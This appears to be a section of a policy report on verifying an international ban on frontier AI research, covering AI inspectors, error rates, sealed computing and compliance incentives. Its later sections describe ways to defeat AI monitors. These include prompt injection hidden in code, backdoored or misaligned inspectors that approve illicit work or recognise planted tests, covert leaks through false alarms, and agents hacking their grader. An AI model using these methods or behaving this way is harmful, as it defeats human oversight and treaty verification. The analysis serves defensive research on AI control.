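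The safety of the ban therefore depends heavily on how much research continues. Scher guesses that 1–10% of the earlier effort would remain, allowing for social stigma, lost investment and criminal penalties, but he calls this speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. If 30,000 people do this research now, the remaining effort would equal the work of 300 to 3,000 people. OpenAI credited about 300 people for GPT-4, although researchers working under a ban would be scattered and short of chips. The guess also covers all frontier research, so one determined state could keep its own programme at full strength while the total fell sharply.

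Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are the best ways to find covert projects, and automated review is the best way to monitor declared ones. He is uncertain how easily states could verify a ban. Baker and colleagues think verification would give governments time to prepare defences before dangerous capabilities spread, and that limits on making chips or on expensive experiments could extend that time. They doubt that verification could hold back a given level of capability forever as chips and methods improve.

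## Whether AI systems could be trusted as inspectors

An AI system could read a rival's training code and report whether it breaks the rules, and its operators could then erase its memory of the code, whereas a human inspector would remember it. Earlier arms control had no such option and, according to Lawfare, tended to rely on people inspecting sensitive things such as nuclear weapons systems.

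Economists call a version of this conflict Arrow's information paradox. A buyer wants to examine information before paying for it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies what changes when a party can credibly promise to forget. In one example, an American agent wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. The KGB won't pay before checking the list, and has no need to pay afterwards. If it could check the list and then forget the names unless it paid, they could make a deal. A state suspected of forbidden research is in a similar position, because the code that would clear it is also the secret it wants to keep. Schlegel and Sun note that a computer program could keep a hidden copy, so the promise to forget is credible only if the technology prevents this.

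### How an inspection would work

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a regulator who wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely. The regulator and the business agree on an AI model, the exact question it will answer and the permitted answers, "yes" and "no". The model reads the company's code, and the regulator sees only the answer. Inspectors checking an AI company could ask such a model whether any training code uses a method missing from the approved list. Scher would have an AI screen all the code at organisations likely to do forbidden research, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents too. People would look at the material only when the AI found a problem.

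Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes a full procedure for data centres. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Small devices on the data centre's network cables turn all the traffic into hashes, which are short fingerprints that do not reveal the data. The devices send the hashes to the inspecting state, and the owner keeps the data.
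2. The inspecting state later picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
3. The owner feeds that data into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre. The computers check it against the hashes, so the owner cannot substitute something harmless.
4. The computers repeat the calculation that the owner claims to have run and check that it gives the recorded output.
5. Inspection software, which may include an AI system, judges whether the job complied with the treaty.
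6. Computers belonging to different parties compare their verdicts. If they agree, both states receive a short finding.

An owner who cannot produce matching data fails the inspection. If the repeated calculation gives a different output, the owner may have lied or the equipment may have failed, so the parties investigate. Inspectors can also recheck old records with better software, so a violator has to evade detection by future tools as well as current ones.

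### What both sides have to check

The inspected state needs to know that the inspector will not leak its secrets, and the inspecting state needs to know that the agreed model produced the verdict. One solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, explain how it identifies the program it is running:

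signature = Sign(secret key, Hash(code), nonce)

The signing key stays inside the hardware. The checking party chooses a new random number, the nonce, for each request, so the owner cannot reuse an old signature. If the hash matches that of the agreed program, that program ran.

Duddu and He built a working system of this kind and tested it on tasks such as answering questions about private documents. They report negligible leakage of sensitive inputs. But they assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, and they exclude leaks through side channels such as timing or power use. China and the United States would each be unwise to trust the other's chips with their secrets.

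Cankaya therefore advises against looking for a chip that both states trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics, and he writes that they have failed at anything beyond extremely simple circuits. In his design, the inspected state, the inspecting state and a third party each supply a computer from a separate supply chain. The parties need to jointly inspect only simple components, such as the glass splitters that send the same signal to every computer. Nuclear inspection has precedents for releasing so little information, such as CIVET, a system that analyses radiation from a warhead and gives inspectors only a go or no-go result.

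Both sides also have to know that the model read genuine records. A commenter on *Auditor in a Box: Tools for Third-Party Auditing*, a LessWrong post about a working prototype, objected that the parties could tamper with the data they submit, and suggested connecting the inspector directly to the data centre. Cankaya's network devices come close to this, since they record traffic before the owner knows which parts inspectors will ask for.

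It is harder to show that nothing was left out. A "no" to the question about training methods covers only the code the model was given, and the company may have run other code elsewhere. The post's solution is a human auditor with broad access, who sets up the automated checks and returns regularly to confirm that they still cover the company's real systems. Baker and colleagues would instead require each state to account for all its large-scale computing. Scher thinks companies could easily add AI research to the uses their automated filters already look for, but would find it very hard to prove to outsiders that the filters cover everything. The filters would also miss anything run in a secret data centre.

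### A million jobs a day

Suppose a country's declared data centres run a million jobs a day, and 10 of them are illicit. An AI inspector catches 95% of illicit jobs and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. On an average day it flags 9.5 illicit jobs and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

People could not investigate so many alarms. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. The AI inspector would raise that many alarms in three days. If human inspectors had to read the records behind each one, they would also see the secrets of about 1,000 innocent jobs a day, which would defeat much of the purpose of using an AI.

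*Auditor in a Box* suggests letting the accused party appeal without showing its data to anyone. It argues that if an alarm is false, some evidence must exist that would clear the accused. The accused could submit that evidence, or propose another question whose answer would settle the matter, and the AI would judge it inside the sealed computer. A public record of failed appeals would expose anyone who kept resubmitting slightly different excuses. Because appeals take little effort, the paper favors accepting more false alarms to miss fewer violations. But a guilty company could invent evidence, and an AI that misread the original job might accept it.

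Random sampling reduces the number of alarms. The formula given earlier for whistleblowers also gives the chance that a random sample includes an illicit job, if p is the share of jobs that are illicit and n is the number of checks. Cankaya points out that the number of checks needed does not depend on the total amount of computing. If 0.1% of jobs are illicit, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of picking one, whether the country runs a million jobs or a billion. In the example, only 0.001% are illicit, so inspectors making 3,000 checks a day would need about 100 days for the same chance, with only about three false alarms a day. That might be soon enough to stop a long training programme, but a small team could finish several experiments by then.

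The inspector could also require stronger evidence before flagging a job. It doesn't need to catch every illicit job, because a project that runs ten a day gives it many chances to detect one. Suppose this stricter setting catches only half of the illicit jobs but wrongly flags 0.001% of innocent ones. It would flag about five real cases and ten false ones a day, so a third of its alarms would be real.

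### Whether two AI checks would be independent

Another approach is to have a second AI examine every job that the first one flags. If the second AI has the same error rates as the first, and their errors are fully independent, it confirms about 9 of the 9.5 illicit jobs and only one of the 1,000 innocent ones. About 90% of the jobs that both AIs flag are illicit.

This improvement depends on the second AI rarely repeating the first one's mistakes. The table shows what happens if it repeats them more often but still confirms nine real cases a day.

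| Share of the first AI's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (fully independent) | 1 | 90% |
| 1% | 10 | 47% |
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 50% | 500 | 2% |

Two AI models are unlikely to be fully independent. Developers train them on much of the same text using similar methods, and sometimes train one model on the output of another. A commenter on *Defense-Favoured Coordination: Design Sketches*, which proposes AI tools for monitoring agreements, warned that tools built on the same class of models would fail in the same situations. Two models may also misjudge the same job because it is hard to classify. For example, an experiment that makes an approved model run faster can look very much like forbidden research.

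Requiring both models to raise an alarm also helps violators, who then need to fool only one of them. If one alarm were enough, violators would have to fool both, but there would be up to 2,000 false alarms a day.

The commenter on *Auditor in a Box* who raised the problem of tampered data also suggested using five models from five countries and deciding by majority vote. If the models' errors were independent, a majority would catch 99.9% of illicit jobs at the rates in the example and raise about one false alarm every 100 days. Both figures would be much worse if the models tended to make the same mistakes.

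Cankaya's three computers protect against tampering with one of them, because the other two would give a different result, but they do not solve this problem. They will all make the same mistakes if they run the same AI model. Using different models would make disagreements common even without tampering, and under his rules each disagreement blocks the finding and starts an investigation.

A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence. If an AI flags some code, inspectors could check whether the chips' power use fits the declared work, since errors in measuring electricity have little to do with errors in reading code. They could also ask the engineers what the job was for. These checks take more effort, so inspectors might need to save them for organisations that the AI flags repeatedly.

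### Hidden loyalty and leaks

The state that builds an inspector could train it to ignore violations that carry a secret mark, such as an unusual variable name. Cankaya lists detecting such backdoors as an open problem. An international body could build the inspector instead, but rival states have usually preferred to do their own inspecting. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in past bilateral agreements.

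States could do the same with AI, with an American model inspecting Chinese data centres and a Chinese model inspecting American ones. Each state would get its verdicts from a model it had built, and would mainly need to be sure that the other side's model could not leak anything.

Even a short answer can leak information. The commenter who suggested the five models also described an inspector that secretly looks for a valuable training technique and raises a false alarm whenever it finds one. The company would win its appeal, but the other state would have learned that the technique was there. The commenter thought this might be acceptable because each false alarm reveals so little. But a million yes-or-no answers a day could carry up to 125 kilobytes, enough to describe a training method in detail. A single answer for the whole site would leak almost nothing, but it would not show investigators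 where to look. States would have to settle on something in between, such as daily answers for each building.

Cankaya's design makes this kind of leak harder, because the inspected state's own computer must produce the same verdict before anything leaves the sealed room. A rigged computer could still send a signal through deliberate mismatches, so he would limit how many mismatches the parties tolerate before investigating.

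### Deceiving the inspector

A company could hide instructions in its code that tell the AI reader to approve it, which is called prompt injection. *Auditor in a Box* notes that such attacks seldom work reliably the first time. However, its prototype uses a model with public weights so that both sides can examine it, and this also lets a violator download the model and practise until an attack works.

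An owner would find it harder to practise deceiving a secret model, but the inspected state could not examine that model for hidden loyalties. States could ease this conflict by agreeing on a dozen public models and choosing one at random after the owner had committed to a fixed set of records. The owner would then need to hide instructions in the records that worked on all twelve models, which would be easier than it sounds because the models would share weaknesses.

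Violators could also divide forbidden research into harmless-looking pieces. One request to a model might ask for a faster way to multiply matrices and another for help measuring a small network's errors. The inspector would have to read both to see the connection, but Shumailov and colleagues require it to forget each job so that nothing can leak later. *Auditor in a Box* suggests keeping encrypted records, with a key that only the sealed computer holds. The inspector could then look for patterns over several months, but the records would contain many company secrets, giving spies a strong reason to try to steal them.

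### A misaligned inspector

The inspector might also have goals of its own. If it wanted AI development to continue, for example, it could approve illicit work. Scher mentions sabotage by the reviewing AI among the things inspectors would have to rule out.

This would be difficult to rule out by watching how the model behaves. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, four respondents commented on Yudkowsky's claim that behaviour cannot reveal facts an AI wants to hide. Three agreed, though one limited the claim to highly intelligent systems and another thought tools for examining a model's internals could help. The fourth thought it depended on how well the system understands its own situation.

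Inspectors could plant known violations among ordinary jobs and count how many the AI catches. This would measure honest errors well, but it would be less useful if the model could recognise the planted cases, because it could then report all of those and ignore the real ones.

The sealed room limits what a misaligned inspector can do, because the inspector has no internet connection, keeps no memory unless the parties allow it, and can only choose between a few answers. The main danger is therefore that a state that trusts a dishonest inspector might cut back on whistleblower programmes and intelligence work that would have found the violations.

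### Whether recognising forbidden research requires the ability to do it

An AI that can recognise an important new training method may understand AI research well enough to invent one. If so, states would need the kind of dangerous AI they want to ban in order to enforce the ban. This objection is most serious for plans to wait for much better AI inspectors, because developers would have to build those models first.

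The usual reply is that recognising something is easier than inventing it. A chemist can identify a known explosive without being able to design a new one. How well this applies to AI depends on what the inspector has to decide under the treaty. An inspector might have to review the modular training method from the earlier example, which halves the cost of training. If the treaty allows only techniques on an approved list, the inspector only has to notice that the method is not on it, and a model that knows the existing methods well could probably do this. If the treaty instead bans work that greatly reduces the cost of training, the inspector has to predict how the method will perform at large scale, which even leading researchers often cannot do without an experiment.

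The reply is also weaker when somebody is hiding the research, because disguised code can be much harder to recognise than to write. Models can also struggle with checks that are easy in principle. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, whether the dots in a network had been coloured so that no two connected dots matched. An ordinary program can check this almost instantly, but the model was right only 35% of the time. It did better when they asked it to write a program to do the checking. Current models are far more capable, but the result still suggests that ordinary software should make every check that people can specify exactly, and the AI should handle only what remains.

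A halt that leaves existing models in use removes much of the circularity. States could choose an inspector from models that were already public when the treaty began, so using it would not introduce any new capability. It would also avoid one of the problems above better than a new model would, since researchers would have had years to study its weaknesses, though violators would have had just as long. Cankaya leaves open whether the progress that makes AI systems more capable also makes the models that monitor them harder to deceive. This question would matter less under a halt, because neither side would be getting much stronger models.

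*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives another reason to prefer older models. It considers designing AI systems to refuse to help break international agreements. This was probably feasible for the models of the time, given a few years of research, but for future systems it might be as hard as alignment in general. The same limit probably applies to building an honest AI inspector.

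### Evidence from current systems

Recent evidence gives some grounds for caution. According to Scher, models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, and researchers lack ways of evaluating them that remain reliable when they do. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program grading them, so AI systems under inspection might attack the inspector without instructions from their owners.

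These findings are about frontier models, many of them working as agents with tools and internet access. An older model that answers yes or no in a sealed room has far fewer ways to cause harm. But inspectors still need to know that it answers honestly, and tests are less reliable for any model that can recognise them.

Tests also provide evidence that AI can screen large amounts of text. In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers that block requests for help with dangerous weapons. They reduced the success rate of a set of automated attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, and the model refused only an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. An inspector with the same rates would catch about as many illicit jobs as the one in the example, but would raise nearly four times as many false alarms. In a public contest soon afterwards, four people got past every stage of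 the defence. A company that wants to make misuse difficult can tolerate a few such breaches, but they are a bigger problem for a treaty, because a state could assign hundreds of skilled people to find a reliable method and then use it every day.

Those classifiers also had a clearer target, because instructions for making a nerve agent are easier to define than research that "materially" advances AI. Classifiers will make more mistakes where people disagree about the right answer. Programmers increasingly use AI tools to review code, and Scher thinks some of these tools could be adapted to look for violations. However, the tools mostly search for accidental bugs and security flaws, so their popularity doesn't show that they can find research a skilled programmer has tried to hide.

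Trials of AI inspectors are at an early stage. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Anthropic's model Claude used measurements such as power consumption and temperature to judge whether chips were training a model or running one. He also describes Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in how customers use Claude. Anthropic has caught coordinated misuse with it, but deliberately does not let its findings trigger penalties automatically.

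*Defense-Favoured Coordination* similarly says that AI can already do a decent job of checking an institution's records if people review the most important findings, but that a fully confidential AI auditor would be technologically difficult to build because it may need to be very reliable. A treaty that began soon could therefore use AI to decide which records deserve attention, as long as a person or a different kind of evidence confirmed each accusation. This would expose more secrets than a perfect AI inspector would, but far fewer than having people read everything.

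States could start testing these systems before they agree on a treaty. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere should build verification tools while political trust is still scarce. AI companies could use the same tools domestically, for example to let an outside auditor confirm every week that they were keeping a safety commitment. Each trial would show how often the inspector was wrong, and teams from rival countries could try to deceive it before anyone's security depended on it.

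## Whether rival states would agree and comply

A government that has signed a ban on AI research will probably keep it only if cheating looks like a bad bet. Suppose that the government gains g if it cheats in secret and loses L if the other states find out and respond, for example with sanctions or sabotage. If they find out with probability p, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p) × g − p × L

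This is negative, so compliance pays, when

p > g / (g + L)

With g = 3 and L = 7, the threshold is 0.3. If inspectors have a 20% chance of catching a violator, cheating is worth +1 and the government cheats. At 50%, cheating is worth −2 and the government complies, so inspectors who would miss half of all covert projects can still deter a government from starting one.

A covert project is also more likely to be detected the longer it runs. Inspectors who have a 20% chance of finding it each year have a 36% chance within two years and 67% within five. In the example, a one-year project would be worth the risk, but a two-year project would not. This adds to the case for halting early, when a covert project would take longer to become dangerous.

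### When detection is not enough

Governments may think that winning the AI race would be decisive. "Whoever wins SI wins," President Trump told reporters in November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI in general.) If that belief raises g from 3 to 63 and L stays at 7, inspectors need a 90% chance of catching the violator. A state that succeeds may also become too powerful for anyone to punish, so L may matter only if the others act before then. MIRI warns that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it expects to get there before others can stop it. The others would probably try to sabotage the project. But if they had their own chips and doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and race too.

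Fear that the other side is cheating has a similar effect. Suppose a government assigns probability q to its rival having a covert project, and expects to lose D if it falls behind. If its own covert project would prevent that loss, its gain from cheating rises from g to g + qD. The table uses D = 20.

| Situation | Gain from secret cheating | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
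| No suspicion of the rival | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| 25% chance that the rival is cheating | 8 | 7 | 53% |
| 50% chance that the rival is cheating | 13 | 7 | 65% |
| Prize thought decisive | 63 | 7 | 90% |

Better inspection makes cheating riskier and gives each government more reason to believe that the other is complying. A false alarm weakens that belief and could push an honest government into starting its own covert project.

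Governments also disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Let s be the chance that the state that builds it can control it, V the value of success and H the harm if control fails. The prize is then

g = s × V − (1 − s) × H

With V = 100 and H = 1,000, a government that puts s at 95% expects a gain of 45. One that puts it at 80% expects a loss of 120, and would not build superintelligence even if there were no inspectors. Two governments with the same V and H can therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about s. Convincing a government of the danger could do more for compliance than any realistic improvement in detection. But a convinced government would also be more afraid of its rival's projects and more willing to attack them.

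### Washington and Beijing

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI's risks, but neither had agreed to slow its development. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that before Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. At the meeting, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

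Afterwards, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China's State Council writes "AI". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. In the model, the channel could reduce suspicion by letting a government explain an accident before its rival mistook it for an attack, but it would do little to help detect a covert project.

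Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He expected the United States and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, but said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Joint work on testing could give inspectors useful practice, but sharing methods is much easier than letting a rival apply them to one's own models.

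Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

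TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard even with inspectors, because an officer who approves whatever the machine recommends leaves the same record as one who thinks carefully. Trump and Xi's understanding extends a pledge that Xi and President Biden made in November 2024 to leave decisions about nuclear weapons to humans. Such promises may establish a shared principle, but they are weak evidence that the two states could agree on a research ban, which would need written definitions and access to companies.

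Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but reports that he gave no details. Frudd quotes him as saying that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulations that would destroy trillions of dollars in value. The same week, Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" in the AI race.

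China's position is harder to establish. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. A government can believe this and still develop AI as fast as possible. The claim that China also wants to keep AI at its current level comes from Trump.

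American export controls complicate any bargain. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department tightened the controls again on 16 November, including the rules on Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres. The United States can't deter China by threatening a penalty it has already imposed. It could offer to lift the controls in return for inspections, but then China would have more chips if the deal failed.

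### The UN call and the middle powers

Other governments have been more willing to ask for international oversight. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a call at the United Nations to keep frontier AI under human control. By then, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

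The leaders want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators access. They want governments to adopt common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA.

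Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and does not define the thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed it. The call also does not directly ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went slightly further the next day by calling for the "responsible pacing" of AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre (2026) reports both speeches in *Statement*. He heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous technologies, and he wants every country to halt the development of recursive self-improvement immediately.

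Some writers think middle powers, meaning influential states other than the two leaders in AI, could act without waiting for the United States and China. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits. Under their plan, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, these countries would agree on red lines before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

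Market access gives these states much more power over what companies sell than over what they build. A developer could sell a tested model in Germany while using a stronger, untested one for its own research. Audits of the whole company would help, if the American government allowed foreign auditors in.

Some of these countries have more power over hardware. The Netherlands, which joined the September call, is home to ASML. MIRI notes that two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. The Dutch and South Korean governments could slow the growth of computing power in the United States as well as China by restricting exports. But they would risk retaliation from both countries, which they depend on for trade, and from the United States, which they also depend on for defence.

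Britain wants an agreement among the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four safeguards: human control, transparency from developers, independent assessment of how they manage risks, and benefits for the public. He hopes leaders will sign it at their summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believes, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

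The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham admitted the world could not wait until the summit to act. His government will nevertheless seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If Kokotajlo's median estimate of when AI research will be fully automated is right, states would have about a year after the summit to turn general principles into inspections.

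An official quoted by Politico described the British approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises the article, says that Burnham will still need approval from the United States and China. A coalition without those two countries could meanwhile draft standards, train inspectors and test them on companies in its own territory, but it could not halt frontier AI development because the leading developers are elsewhere.

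### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it in 1972, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that the government founded in 1973–74 and presented as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Ken Alibek, its deputy director before he moved to the United States, said it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. Its scientists worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox weapons.

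The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. President Boris Yeltsin did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992. That year, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been on a single day and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

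Both parts of the compliance model failed, because the chance of detecting a violation was low and the other states had no good way to punish one. The secrecy also fed Soviet suspicion of the United States. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but Alibek wrote that he kept believing the United States had a secret one until he visited former weapons sites there in December 1991.

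Biopreparat's history shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. The first senior scientist to describe it in detail to Western governments was Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, about 15 years after the program began. If roughly one in 30,000 employees comes forward over such a period, a covert AI project with 300 equally controlled employees has about a 1% chance of being exposed by a whistleblower. This estimate is crude because it comes from one closed society that let few scientists travel. American AI researchers change jobs and talk to journalists, which would make them much harder to silence.

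Like Soviet biological weapons research, AI research can be hidden inside legitimate civilian institutions and leaves few traces visible by satellite. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet case does not show that inspection would have failed. In 1992, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to suspected sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, mainly over access to military facilities. Inspectors under an AI treaty would probably meet the same resistance at military data centres.

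### Nuclear treaties with inspection

American and Soviet leaders also distrusted each other on nuclear weapons, yet they made treaties that worked for decades. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. Soviet inspectors lived near a missile plant in Magna, Utah, and American inspectors lived near one in Votkinsk. Each team could check departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

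Satellites helped to find treaty violations at sites that no inspector had visited, but detection did not always bring quick compliance. In 1983, American intelligence discovered a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 did not allow one. The Soviet government claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit the violation and agree to dismantle the radar until 1989.

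These treaties are good evidence that hostile states will accept intrusive inspections if each gains from them. They support the case for monitoring large data centres, which are also big, expensive and slow to move. They are much weaker evidence for a ban on research, because they mostly limited weapons and left each country's laboratories free to design better ones.

The ABM Treaty came closest to limiting research, since it banned the development of mobile and space-based systems for shooting down missiles. American officials explained in 1972 that this ban started at field testing, which satellites could observe, and did not cover earlier laboratory work. In 1985, the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty allowed much more testing of systems based on new technology, and the two sides argued about this for years. An AI agreement could similarly forbid large experiments and allow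 small ones. This would be easier to verify, but Barnett found that many innovations need only small experiments.

Hiding missiles also offered less advantage than hiding an AI project might. Each side had thousands of warheads, so a few dozen more would not have let it win a war, and the treaties could tolerate small violations. A covert AI project that reached superintelligence first might give its owner a decisive advantage, so an AI agreement would need either much better detection or a large gap between what violators could achieve and what would be dangerous.

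### States that stay out or leave

MIRI's draft treaty would offer states benefits for joining and restrict trade with those that stay out. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and richer states would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Members would deny outsiders chips and chipmaking equipment, and could refuse to import AI services from them. MIRI expects outsiders' existing chips to lose their value over time as they wear out and become obsolete.

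A country outside the agreement could still hire researchers from member countries or host their covert projects. To discourage this, members would pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to recruit. MIRI concedes that algorithmic progress outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks this would take a state with little computing power many years. That estimate is plausible for a small country but not for China.

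If a state moved towards ASI, members would first impose sanctions, then use cyberattacks to interrupt the project, and finally seize or disable its hardware. These measures would apply to members and non-members. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how states have dealt with forbidden nuclear programmes.

The examples give little reason to expect sanctions alone to work. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, and heavy sanctions have not made it disarm. Sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on a data centre in the United States or China could start a nuclear war. Plan A's sites in third countries are meant to reduce that risk.

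The United States and China would therefore have to deter each other from cheating mainly by threatening to resume their own development. This threat is credible, since each would want to resume if the other cheated. But carrying it out would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, so a government might hesitate to act on ambiguous evidence. A violator could exploit this hesitation with a series of small breaches, none serious enough to justify ending the treaty.

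A state can also leave a treaty openly. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty need to give only three months' notice, and the INF Treaty required six. The United States gave notice under the INF Treaty in February 2019, after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile, and left that August. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state has to help neutralise its chip clusters and other assets that could help it build ASI. The remaining members could still act against it after it left if it raced to build ASI.

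A government that leaves an agreement because it wants to race ahead in AI has little reason to give up its chips first. A rule requiring it to do so would work best if other states already had some physical control over the chips, such as switches that can disable them. Without that control, a year's notice of withdrawal would mainly give other states time to prepare.

### A planned end and a sudden collapse

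A pause that ends on a fixed date becomes harder to enforce as the date approaches, even if the gain from cheating stays the same, because a state caught cheating has fewer years of benefits to lose. Suppose the loss from detection, L, is a penalty of 2 plus 1 for each remaining year of the agreement's benefits. With five years left, L is 7 and inspectors need a 30% chance of detection, as in the first example. With one year left, L is 3 and they need 50%. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by setting no end date, but governments may tire of a treaty with no visible end.

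States could raise the limits in steps instead of lifting them all at once. If they tripled MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP every year, the cap would reach the estimated size of GPT-6 Astra's training run in almost six years. Developers would be able to match that model's capabilities sooner if algorithms had improved in the meantime. Inspectors could test the new models at each step, and states could stop raising the limits if inspectors found something alarming.

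An unplanned end to a treaty is more dangerous than a planned one. Belrose's objection that AI would leap ahead after a pause is stronger here, because the states would resume work in the middle of a dispute. The size of the leap depends on how many chips and how much algorithmic progress accumulated during the pause. Suppose a treaty limits only the size of training runs and collapses after five years. If each year the stock of chips doubled and algorithms became three times as efficient, developers would have 6^5, or almost 7,800, times as much effective computation as at the start. If the treaty had also frozen the stock of chips and slowed algorithmic progress to 12% a year, they would have less than twice as much.

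Limiting chips and research as well as training is therefore a reasonable answer to Belrose, and so is Plan A's rule that states destroy the computing capacity they have added. But both answers assume that the limits work until the treaty fails. If the treaty fails because one state has been cheating, that state may already have better algorithms and hidden chips, and the others will have to decide how to respond before they know how far ahead it is.

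Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later. Neither event gave either country a sudden advantage, because new missiles take years to build and both sides could already destroy each other. If an AI halt collapsed, however, companies that still had their chips could begin a large training run within weeks.
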